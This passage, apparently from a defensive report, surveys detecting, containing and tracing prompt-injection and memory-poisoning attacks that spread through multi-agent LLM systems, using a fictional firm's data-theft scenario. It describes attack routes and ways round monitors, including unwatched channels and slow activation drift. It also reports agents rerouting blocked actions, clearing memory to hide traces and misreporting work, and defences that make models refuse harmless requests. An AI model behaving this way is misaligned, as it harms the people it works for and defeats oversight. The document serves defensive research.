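Label tracking needs software at every point where data enters, moves or leaves. Another group of detectors infers from the agents' messages how far an attack has spread. Two early examples, both from 2025, are G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. G-Safeguard trains a graph neural network, a program that evaluates each node using its own features and those of its neighbours, on labelled examples of attacks. BlindGuard learns from normal runs and artificially corrupted ones, so it needs no examples of real attacks. Both classify each agent as harmless or malicious.

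In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that this division overlooks honest agents that an attack has converted. They call an agent "attacking" if the attacker directly manipulates its prompt, memory or tools. They call it "infected" if the attacker does not control it directly and it answers correctly at first but gives the attacker's answer in a later round. At Tarn, Intake would count as attacking, although it is honest, and Orchestrator as infected.

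Distinguishing attacking agents from infected ones matters because infected agents keep spreading the attack. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues defended against attacking agents but not infected ones. After three rounds, the share of misled agents was higher than with a defence against both, by 30 per cent for attacks through tools and 11 per cent for attacks through memory.

The detector INFA-Guard converts each of the agents' replies and messages into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each agent, it combines the numbers for the latest reply, their change since the previous round and their average so far. A graph neural network then estimates the probability that the agent is attacking and the probability that it is infected. Different parts of the neural network handle early and late rounds, because an infection looks different as it develops.

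An infection has to come from somewhere, so an infected agent should have at least one attacking or infected neighbour. During training, the detector receives a penalty when its estimates break this rule:

penalty = P × (1 − A)² × (1 − I)²

P is the estimated probability that the agent is infected, A is the highest probability of attack among its neighbours, and I is the highest probability of infection among them. If P is 0.8 and both A and I are 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52. If A rises to 0.9 because one neighbour is very probably attacking, the penalty falls to about 0.006.

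INFA-Guard uses the same idea to correct its results during a run. It treats an apparently infected agent as a false alarm if the agent has no suspicious neighbour, is more than two steps from any known attacker and shows no clear rise in its probability of infection. Otherwise, it also marks the agent's most suspicious neighbour. This rule can fail if the graph is incomplete. If an agent were infected through a shared file that the graph leaves out, the infection would seem to have no source, and INFA-Guard might clear the agent or wrongly mark a neighbour.

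INFA-Guard needs training data that labels the attacking and infected agents, and it must observe at least one round before it can identify them. Its language-model calls add 7 to 10 per cent to the text that the agents' own models process. Without retraining, it reduced the share of misled agents from 20.9 to 9.1 per cent in groups of 20 and from 17.3 to 9.2 per cent in groups of 50.

### Expanding a suspicious part of the graph

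PropGuard, the system that Yan and colleagues built on their graph of agents and rounds, also recovers the route an attack took. It keeps two versions of each node. One contains only the agent's reply, which is quick to analyse. The other adds the messages the agent received, its memory and what its tools returned. The search has five steps:

1. A small graph neural network gives each node a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the replies alone.
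2. The three nodes with the highest scores become starting points.
3. From each starting point, a small language model reads the full record of the surrounding nodes. It adds one neighbouring node at a time to the suspicious part of the graph, or stops.
4. A larger model examines every node in the combined result and decides whether it is harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself.
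5. Harmful nodes with no earlier harmful node leading to them count as the sources.

If Mailer₅ had the highest score at Tarn, the search could move back through Orchestrator₄, Records₃ and Orchestrator₂ to Intake₁. PropGuard would report Intake₁ as the source because it has no harmful predecessor among the agents.

Yan and colleagues trained the model in step 3 on simulated attacks with known routes. They rewarded it for matching the route and penalized it for each node it added, which taught it when to stop. Training took about ten hours on eight high-end graphics processors. All the training groups were randomly connected, but the model also worked on groups connected as chains, trees and stars.

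The learned search was clearly better than simple rules. In random networks with no defence, poisoned memory misled 45.7 per cent of agents. Adding all neighbours layer by layer reduced this to 30.0 per cent, always adding the neighbour with the highest risk score to 21.0 per cent, and the learned search to 7.7 per cent. The learned search can also recover from bad starting points. In one memory attack, all three starting points were honest agents that the attack had influenced, but PropGuard still found every true source, along with one innocent agent.

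Both papers test INFA-Guard with GPT-4o-mini in randomly connected groups, but their results differ. The table gives the share of misled agents after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence (Zhou and colleagues) | INFA-Guard (Zhou and colleagues) | No defence (Yan and colleagues) | INFA-Guard (Yan and colleagues) | PropGuard (Yan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
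| Misleading prompts, knowledge questions | 41.0% | 15.0% | 44.3% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Manipulated tools | 67.5% | 2.1% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

INFA-Guard let through 2.1 per cent of attacks using manipulated tools in its developers' test and 17.7 per cent in Yan and colleagues' test, although both followed the same protocol for setting up the groups. Timing may explain the difference, because INFA-Guard is designed to step in after every round, while Yan and colleagues applied the defences after three rounds. Each team's own system did best in its own test, and the gap between INFA-Guard's two results is larger than PropGuard's lead over it.

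These figures measure detection and repair together. They don't show what share of infected agents each system found, since a good repair can make up for imprecise detection. Most of the attacks tried to make agents answer quiz questions wrongly. A later round can correct a wrong answer but can't recall an email, so to use PropGuard against the theft, Tarn would have to hold M6 until the search had finished.

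### Reading a model's internal activity

Graph-based detectors usually assume that agents work in rounds. Many real groups, including Tarn's, have no common clock, so each agent starts when it has a task and its inputs are ready. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, which needs neither rounds nor a graph. It compares a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it produces text, with those from normal work.

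The method has little to compute. AcMAS takes the activations in the model's last layer at the last piece of text it generates, and scales this list of numbers to length 1. Averaging such lists over normal runs gives a prototype, μ. For a new answer with the scaled list h, the distance from normal work is

δ = 1 − h · μ

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching numbers. AcMAS marks the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments. About 50 normal runs were enough for a good prototype.

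Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on five sets of tasks with the open model gpt-oss-20b. Some of the attacks imitated the format and style of ordinary questions. The table shows the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, across the five sets.

| Detector | Agents working in rounds | Agents working independently |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 |

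In the paper's summary, the graph-based methods' score falls from 0.72 when agents work in rounds to 0.38 when they work independently. This overstates the drop for both G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, because 0.72 is close to G-Safeguard's score alone, while 0.38 matches the average of the two. Even so, AcMAS has a large lead in both settings.

AcMAS could also check every answer before delivery, because reading the activations and calculating the distance took only about 3 milliseconds. Gemma was too slow to do this in Gosmar and Dahl's test. However, AcMAS had a false-positive rate of 4 to 7 per cent, which would still produce far more false alarms than true ones where attacks are rare.

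AcMAS needs access to a model's internal activations, which companies that offer models over the internet don't normally give customers. If Tarn ran Records on its own computer and the other agents through such a service, AcMAS could check only Records. Each type of model needs its own prototype. Performance also drops when the agents move to a new kind of work, though Xu and colleagues report that 50 to 100 normal runs of the new work largely restore it. They leave open what happens when an attacker shifts the activations slowly enough to stay below the threshold.

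AcMAS looks for departures from normal work rather than harm, so a rare but legitimate task may look abnormal. Missing a harmful request is more worrying at Tarn, because Records answers a colleague's request with a customer list both in M4 and on refund day. Its activations could look normal both times. AcMAS also marks agents one by one, so an owner would still need a record of messages to reconstruct the route.

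### How far an attack has spread

ORBIT summarises the extent of an attack in one number, the propagation depth. A language model reads the record of a run and gives each agent a compromise score C: 0 if the agent refused, 0.5 if it planned steps that would advance the attack but did not carry them out, and 1 if it took harmful action. The depth is the mean over all n agents:

propagation depth = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n

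In the full theft at Tarn, Orchestrator, Records and Mailer each score 1. Intake might score 0.5, because it only prepared the task, and Coder scores 0 because the attack never reached it. The depth is 3.5/5 = 0.7. If Records refuses the request, Orchestrator has only planned the theft. Intake and Orchestrator then score 0.5 each, the others score 0, and the depth is 0.2.

The measure is useful for comparing defences within the same group of agents, because it falls when a defence shortens the chain, even if the first step still happens. It is less useful for comparing different groups. Adding five idle agents would halve the depth of the full theft to 0.35, although the attacker would receive the same list. Five agents that all planned harm but did none would have a greater depth, 0.5. ORBIT therefore reports separately whether any agent reached a score of 1.

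In ORBIT's tests, checks on single actions that helped against one compromised agent did not measurably help against colluding ones.

### Choosing which channels to watch

Checking every message takes time and raises false alarms, so an owner may want to inspect only some channels (one-way links between two agents). *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks channels by the damage that false information could do if it entered there. The method requires no examples of attacks, only a map of the system and some ordinary tasks with known answers.

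MESA gives each channel eight scores. Six come from the map: how many of the shortest routes between agents use the channel, how long a detour would be, whether any detour exists, and three measures of how well connected the two agents are. Good connections lower the score, because an agent with several sources can compare them. The last two scores measure how much the accuracy of the results falls in ordinary runs when software either removes the channel or replaces its messages with empty phrases. MESA converts each score to a rank from 0 to 1 and averages the eight ranks.

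Tarn has eight channels, one in each direction between Orchestrator and each of its four workers. The map can't rank any of them above the others, because every channel is the only way to or from its worker, all eight lie on the same number of shortest routes, and the differences in connections cancel out between the two directions. So Tarn's ranking would depend entirely on the two tests with ordinary tasks.

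These tests were also the most informative part of MESA in the experiments. Li and colleagues used a customer-service system with five roles, including a database agent and a supervisor, and altered the messages on one channel at a time. On average, the most damaging 20 per cent of channels accounted for 59 per cent of the successful attacks. The top 10 per cent of channels in MESA's ranking accounted for 33.9 per cent. The same share of channels accounted for 16.9 per cent when ranked from the map alone, 15.5 per cent when chosen at random, and 39.6 per cent with the best possible choice in hindsight.

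Li and colleagues then added a detector that checks whether the claims in a message agree with the recipient's other evidence.

| Channels watched | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Watching a fifth of the channels was almost as effective as watching all of them and disrupted ordinary work less. But the detector stopped only about a third of attacks even when it read every channel, and ranking the channels well can't make up for that.

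The advantage was smaller where agents shared the same information. In debates between identical agents, altering a channel rarely changed the outcome, so the owner's choice of which channel to watch made little difference. MESA also assumes fixed channels, which makes it hard to use in systems that create new agents during a job.

MESA's ranking can be misleading for data theft because it is based on how much each channel affects the correctness of the result, and a channel can leak customer data without affecting any result. Tarn should watch the channels from Records to Orchestrator and from Orchestrator to Mailer regardless of their rank, because the bank list has to pass through both.

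An attacker who knows which channels the owner watches can use the others. Li and colleagues let an attacker alter three channels while the defender protected two. When the defender always protected the two top-ranked channels, 9.2 per cent of attacks succeeded if the attacker knew only the ranking, and 58.3 per cent if the attacker also knew which channels were protected. When the defender instead picked two of the top four at random before each run, the better-informed attacker's success rate fell to 47.8 per cent, and the other's rose only to 12.8 per cent. An owner who can't watch every channel should therefore keep the selection secret and change it often.

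## Stopping a cascade and finding where it began

After a check marks a message, Tarn has to choose a response. It can attach a note and let the message through, or go as far as restoring every agent from a backup. The table lists eight responses, from least to most disruptive.

| Response | What it can stop at Tarn | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate the message | M4, if a note on M3 about its origin leads Records to refuse | Records still reads the request and may obey it |
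| Hold it for a person | M6, until the clerk has looked at it | Orchestrator and Mailer already have the bank list |
| Rewrite it | The leak in M4, if software removes the account numbers | Orchestrator still has the attacker's task from M2 |
| Block it | M3, M6 or the script in M8 | The sender may look for another way |
| Revoke credentials | M4, if Records loses access to the database, or M6, if Mailer loses the right to send | Other agents keep any data they have already received |
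| Quarantine the agent | M3, M5 and M8, if Tarn isolates Orchestrator after M2 | Ordinary work that needs Orchestrator stops too |
| Clean memory and shared files | A second theft that starts from a stored copy of the instruction | Everything the agents did before the cleaning |
| Restore an earlier state | Lasting damage to Tarn's own files, if M8's script changed any | Emails, payments and uploads that have left Tarn |

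None of these brings back data that has left the company. After M6, the attacker has 240 names and account numbers, and Tarn can only limit the damage by warning the bank and the customers. Passwords are easier to deal with because Tarn can replace any that M8's script copied, if it finds out which ones. Holding M6 for ten minutes would protect the customers better than shutting down all five agents an hour later.

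### Notes, holds, rewrites and blocks

A note is the weakest response because it works only if the recipient's model follows it. Labels on messages or untrusted text made little or no difference in the experiments by Lee and Tiwari and by Lan and colleagues. A note on M3 could include more information than those labels did, for instance that the task comes from an outside email and that the clerk has not confirmed it, but Records could still ignore it.

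Holding a message makes sense for actions that nobody can reverse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Cordon, a system that puts outgoing actions in an outbox and checks the combined flow before releasing them. At Tarn, M6 would wait in the outbox while software or the clerk traced it back to M1. But if the outbox held every email, the clerk would soon have too many to read carefully.

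Rewriting and blocking can leave the legitimate part of a job intact. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), an agent had to book a lunch, but a message from another agent also told it to forward a private birthday invitation to an unrelated person. A gate blocked only the forwarding. In 24 pairs of runs, with and without the gate, the agent succeeded only with the gate in 12, both times in nine and neither time in three. In the lunch example the agent made the same booking in both runs, so the score apparently rose only because the benchmark fails any run that includes the forbidden action. The results therefore don't show that the gate makes agents better at legitimate work.

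When an action is blocked, agents may also look for another way to do it. If software stops M6, Mailer reports a failure, and Orchestrator might ask Coder to upload the bank list instead. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) proposes a framework that carries security requirements over to the new plan and checks them again before any sensitive action. The framework prevented every loss of protection that the researchers observed in their enforcement tests. Tarn would therefore do better to forbid sending the bank list to that address by any route than to forbid one email from Mailer.

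### Cutting off an honest agent

Quarantining the source of an attack has different effects from quarantining an agent that the source has misled. Blocking the outsider's address stops new instructions from that address without disrupting Tarn. Isolating Mailer stops M6, but it also stops every ordinary email. The attacker can still send Intake another message, and Orchestrator still has the false task. INFA-Guard distinguishes attacking agents from infected ones partly for this reason.

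Xu and colleagues compared defences that isolate suspicious agents with one that corrects them. On a set of common-sense questions, groups of agents were 98.9 per cent accurate without an attack and 16.1 per cent accurate when attacked with no defence. Accuracy recovered to 78.9 per cent with G-Safeguard and 73.5 per cent with BlindGuard, which both isolate agents, and to 98.6 per cent with AcMAS, which corrects them. Isolation removes an agent's contribution even when other agents depend on it. But AcMAS was also much better at finding the right agents, so correction alone doesn't explain the gap.

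Correction has to cover the agent's working text as well as its last answer. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents a half-finished harmful task and told them to continue. In 20 scenarios with four set-ups, agents took a prohibited action in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks but in 40 to 95 per cent of inherited ones. The results for inherited tasks were also 5 to 45 percentage points worse than for direct requests for the same harm. The researchers generated the unfinished work with a modified model, so the rates may differ for work that real agents pass on. Still, it would be risky for Tarn to release Orchestrator with its old conversation intact, or to replace it with a new agent that reads Orchestrator's notes.

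A quarantine also has to block unintended connections between agents. Wu and colleagues started two copies of a coding agent's environment in separate containers, which are isolated spaces for running software. With the default settings, both containers were on the same network, and one could read a file from the other. Turning off the receiving container's network blocked this without stopping its local work, so an owner can cut an agent off from the others and keep it running for examination.

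Revoking credentials is sometimes a narrower alternative. If Records has its own database password, Tarn can revoke it while Records continues to answer questions that need no customer data. If several agents share one password, revoking it cuts off database access for all of them.

### Cleaning memory and restoring a backup

Deleting the attacker's email is not enough, because Orchestrator may have saved Intake's version of the task and Records may have saved the quotation in M7. A search for the attacker's phrases would miss Intake's paraphrase, so Tarn needs to find everything derived from M1, whatever its wording. A day without further incidents is weak evidence that the system is clean, since one stored instruction took effect after about 46 hours.

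In PropGuard, Yan and colleagues have a model clean the part of the source agent's state that carried the attack, write a new reply to the original task, and rerun the later steps from there.

Restoring a backup is more drastic because it also discards legitimate work done since the backup was made. The backup has to date from before M1 arrived, which may be long before the alarm. Even after the restore, if M1 is still in the mailbox, Intake can read it again and restart the theft.

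Restoring a backup does not undo actions taken outside the system. Suppose Tarn restores a backup from the middle of a refund run. The bank has already paid some refunds, but the agents' restored records show them as unpaid. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that a restored agent may write a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. It cites tests of five frameworks in which flaws in restoring saved states led to a double payment, unauthorised mail forwarding and a way past a malware check. Tarn should ask the bank which refund requests it has received before sending any again.

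When an action can't be undone, a compensating action may offset it, such as asking a customer to return a second refund. Planarian, a system in the same paper, records such actions in advance and runs them during a restore. This works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds, and none exists for a stolen customer list.

There is little evidence of how well recovery works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, singles out 27 of 435 works in its discussion of recovery. None of the 27 reports all three of the basic measures, which are how often recovery succeeds after corruption, how much information it loses, and how much time and computing it takes.

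### The price of suspicious agents

An owner can also try to make agents resist malicious messages, so that a chain ends without outside help. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested whether this makes agents less cooperative. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a project manager, a safety consultant and a technician that ran a robot. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of them an instruction intended to cause an explosion. The first recipient was never the manager, who had authority over the others, or the technician, who would probably have obeyed without spreading the instruction.

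The researchers compared two kinds of defence. The first was an instruction in the system prompt telling agents to watch for malicious messages. The second, a "vaccine", gave agents a false memory of having safely handled such a message, for example a request to send the laboratory's microscopes to an unknown address. Each kind had a passive version, in which the agent only resisted, and an active version, in which it also warned the others.

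Robustness was the share of runs without an explosion, with 36 runs for each model and defence. To measure cooperation, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how often the agents complied, in 180 trials for each model and defence. The table shows the average across the models tested and the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Defence | Robustness, average | Cooperation, average | Robustness, GPT-4o | Cooperation, GPT-4o |
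|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

With instructions, GPT-4o prevented every explosion but refused most harmless requests that looked odd. Vaccines protected it equally or almost as well without causing these refusals. The perfect scores each rest on 36 safe runs, which are still compatible with a failure rate of about 8 per cent. No defence helped every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness fell from 86.1 per cent to 72.2 and 66.7 per cent with the two instructions, and the passive vaccine left GPT-4o-mini at 50 per cent.

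Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd instructions is only a rough measure of cooperation. M3 is an odd request in the middle of the month, so Records would be right to refuse it then. The loss of cooperation would matter at Tarn if Records also refused the same request on refund day. Active defences also risk spreading false alarms when agents readily warn one another, as happened on Microsoft's platform.

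All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer tests have more varied results. In *ORBIT*'s coding test, which used GPT-5.4, a security instruction did not detectably reduce the number of completed tasks. It also gave little protection. A compromised agent succeeded in 64 per cent of runs with the instruction and 72 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A similar instruction reduced Qwen3-235B's rate of harmful browsing from 36 to 7 per cent when users directly requested such browsing. ORBIT doesn't contradict the older result, because it counts completed tasks rather than odd requests accepted.

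*Ajar* (2026) tested defences that limit an agent's permissions, using Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers ran 97 harmless tasks with and without each defence. Two defences left almost the same amount of unnecessary permission open, but the share of harmless tasks that agents could complete differed by 37 percentage points between them. One reason for such gaps is that refusing a single step can end a whole task if later steps depend on that step.

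*SafeFlow* accounts for lost harmless work by reporting "paired success", a combined score that rewards a defence for both blocking harmful work and preserving harmless work. A defence that refuses everything scores zero. On the SafeArena benchmark, SafeFlow's system raised paired success from 24.2 to 75.1 per cent. Together, the newer tests suggest that how much a defence hinders a system depends on its mechanism, and that some mechanisms that hinder it little protect against only some attacks.

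### From a suspicious action back to its source

After stopping M6, Tarn still doesn't know how the attack got in or what else it did. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an agent to download a program and upload it to a code repository. An instruction on the download page made the agent register the attacker's access key and later clear its own working memory. An auditor who noticed only the cleared memory would leave the key in place. Tracing the attack would let the auditor find the key and revoke it.

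AgentTracer starts from a suspicious tool call and works in four steps:

1. It finds the call in the log, along with the user's last request before it, and ignores the rest of the log.
2. It reads the reasoning records, which are the notes a model writes before each tool call, and uses them to link each call to the content that prompted it.
3. It works out which actions, targets and conditions the user's request allows, including ordinary preparation such as finding a file before sending it. It then marks the calls that fall outside these limits.
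4. It follows the marked calls backwards. If they lead to outside content, such as a web page, it reports that content as the source.

The second step can connect calls that exchange no data. The call that cleared the memory used no data from the earlier call that registered the key, so a method that only follows data would miss the link between them.

The researchers tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks, half from the AgentDyn collection and half from InjecAgent. They mixed these with five months of normal logs, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer identified the exact log line where the attack entered in 93.3 per cent of the AgentDyn cases and 95.0 per cent of the InjecAgent cases. It recovered about 90 per cent of the malicious calls, and about 94 per cent of the calls it reported were part of the attack. The normal logs add less difficulty than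 their volume suggests, because the first step removes most of them.

In a test on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the entry point in 94 per cent of cases. AgentArmor, the best of the other methods, found it in 76 per cent, and the general-purpose agent Codex in 70 per cent. AgentArmor recovered slightly more of the malicious calls than AgentTracer (94 per cent against 88), but only 54 per cent of the calls it reported belonged to the attack. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some competing methods from their published descriptions, which may have disadvantaged them.

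AgentTracer's most serious limitation is that it depends on reasoning records. When the researchers linked calls by their order in time instead, accuracy in identifying the entry point fell from 91 to 74 per cent, and the share of malicious calls recovered fell from 90 to 59 per cent. Even with the records, the model that reads them sometimes extracts the wrong file or action, or treats two names for the same thing as two things. A model's stated reasoning may also differ from what drove its choice. AgentTracer reduces this risk by using a stated decision only if the log contains a matching tool call.

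Agents also deviate from their instructions without being attacked. In 100 logs with no injection, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5 per cent). It also correctly marked 25 other steps in which the agent had deviated on its own. It attributes the marked steps to an attack only if they trace back to outside content.

The method would face other problems in Tarn. The clerk's order to "deal with the new email" is so broad that step 3 would have little to compare M5 with. M8 is harder still, because AgentTracer could show that Coder ran a script but not what the script did. And if an instruction waits in memory until a later session, the trace has to continue in an older log. Yao and colleagues tried this on 45 cases and found the entry point in more than 85 per cent, but they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

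### Following harm through source code

Many logs record that an agent "searched the knowledge base" but not which part of the program did so or which document it loaded. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, use the application's source code to supply the missing details. Their tool, Origin, looks for the entry point, which is the call in the program that first brought in the malicious content.

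In one incident, a research assistant produced a report with false information. Its code had 1,895 calls that could have let in untrusted content, and only 377 of them could be ruled out from the log. Origin traces how data can move from each call through the program, and sorts the program's functions by purpose, such as receiving requests, using memory or writing prompts for the model. An investigator can then list all routes from stored documents to the model's prompt, choose the likely start and end, and ask for the exact path between them.

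Cai and colleagues examined eight incidents in five applications. In each, an investigator using Origin found the correct entry point with two or four queries. The first queries narrowed the search to between 6 and 36 per cent of the data-flow graph. Two established code-analysis tools, Joern and CodeQL, failed to find the correct path in any incident, even when the researchers gave them both ends.

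In one MetaGPT incident, an architect agent wrote a specification to a file, and an attacker altered the file. An engineer agent then read it and wrote code for the attacker's version of the task. Origin traced the data back from the harmful code through 14 functions to the call that read the file. The agents had exchanged the file as the designers intended, but nothing checked it before the engineer used it. Source code can't show who altered the file or when, so an investigator would still need a record of changes to it.

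Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate of about 70 per cent. The researchers also added one of Origin's sorting rules after finding in these case studies that it was needed, so new applications would be a harder test. Origin is designed for programs whose code fixes the order of the steps. It generally can't trace agents such as OpenClaw, where the model chooses each next step, and Tarn's Orchestrator works in much the same way. Origin's tracing can also fail when a software framework, rather than the application's own code, determines which function to call.

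### What a log must hold

No method can recover a link that nobody recorded, so the log needs to include at least five facts about each message. The table shows these facts for M4.

| Field | Entry for M4 | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Records | Tarn can't tell which agent to examine |
| Recipient | Orchestrator | Tarn can't tell who now has the list |
| Parent message | M3 | The trail back to M1 ends here |
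| Data read | Names and account numbers of customers 001 to 240 | Tarn can't tell which customers to warn |
| Tool called | Database query, with its exact terms | Tarn has only the agent's word for what it did |

The software that delivers messages should fill in these fields, because agents sometimes misreport their own work. A message can have several parents. M5 depends on both the task in M2 and the list in M4. The log should also include the time, the clerk's original order and any reasoning record. For a shared file, the log should record the name of each writer and a fingerprint of the contents, which is a short code that changes when the file does. In the MetaGPT incident, comparing the fingerprint taken after the architect wrote the file with one taken before the engineer read it would have exposed the change.

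Cai and colleagues suggest using what each investigation finds to improve later logs. Once developers know which call the attack entered through, they can record that call's inputs, such as the name of the document it loads. The owner of a knowledge base with hundreds of documents could then remove the poisoned one without searching them all.

The log must be out of the agents' reach, since an attack that makes an agent clear its memory could also make it delete the log. The log should refer to protected data by record number instead of copying the data. Tarn also has to keep the log long enough to connect a theft with an instruction that an agent stored days earlier.
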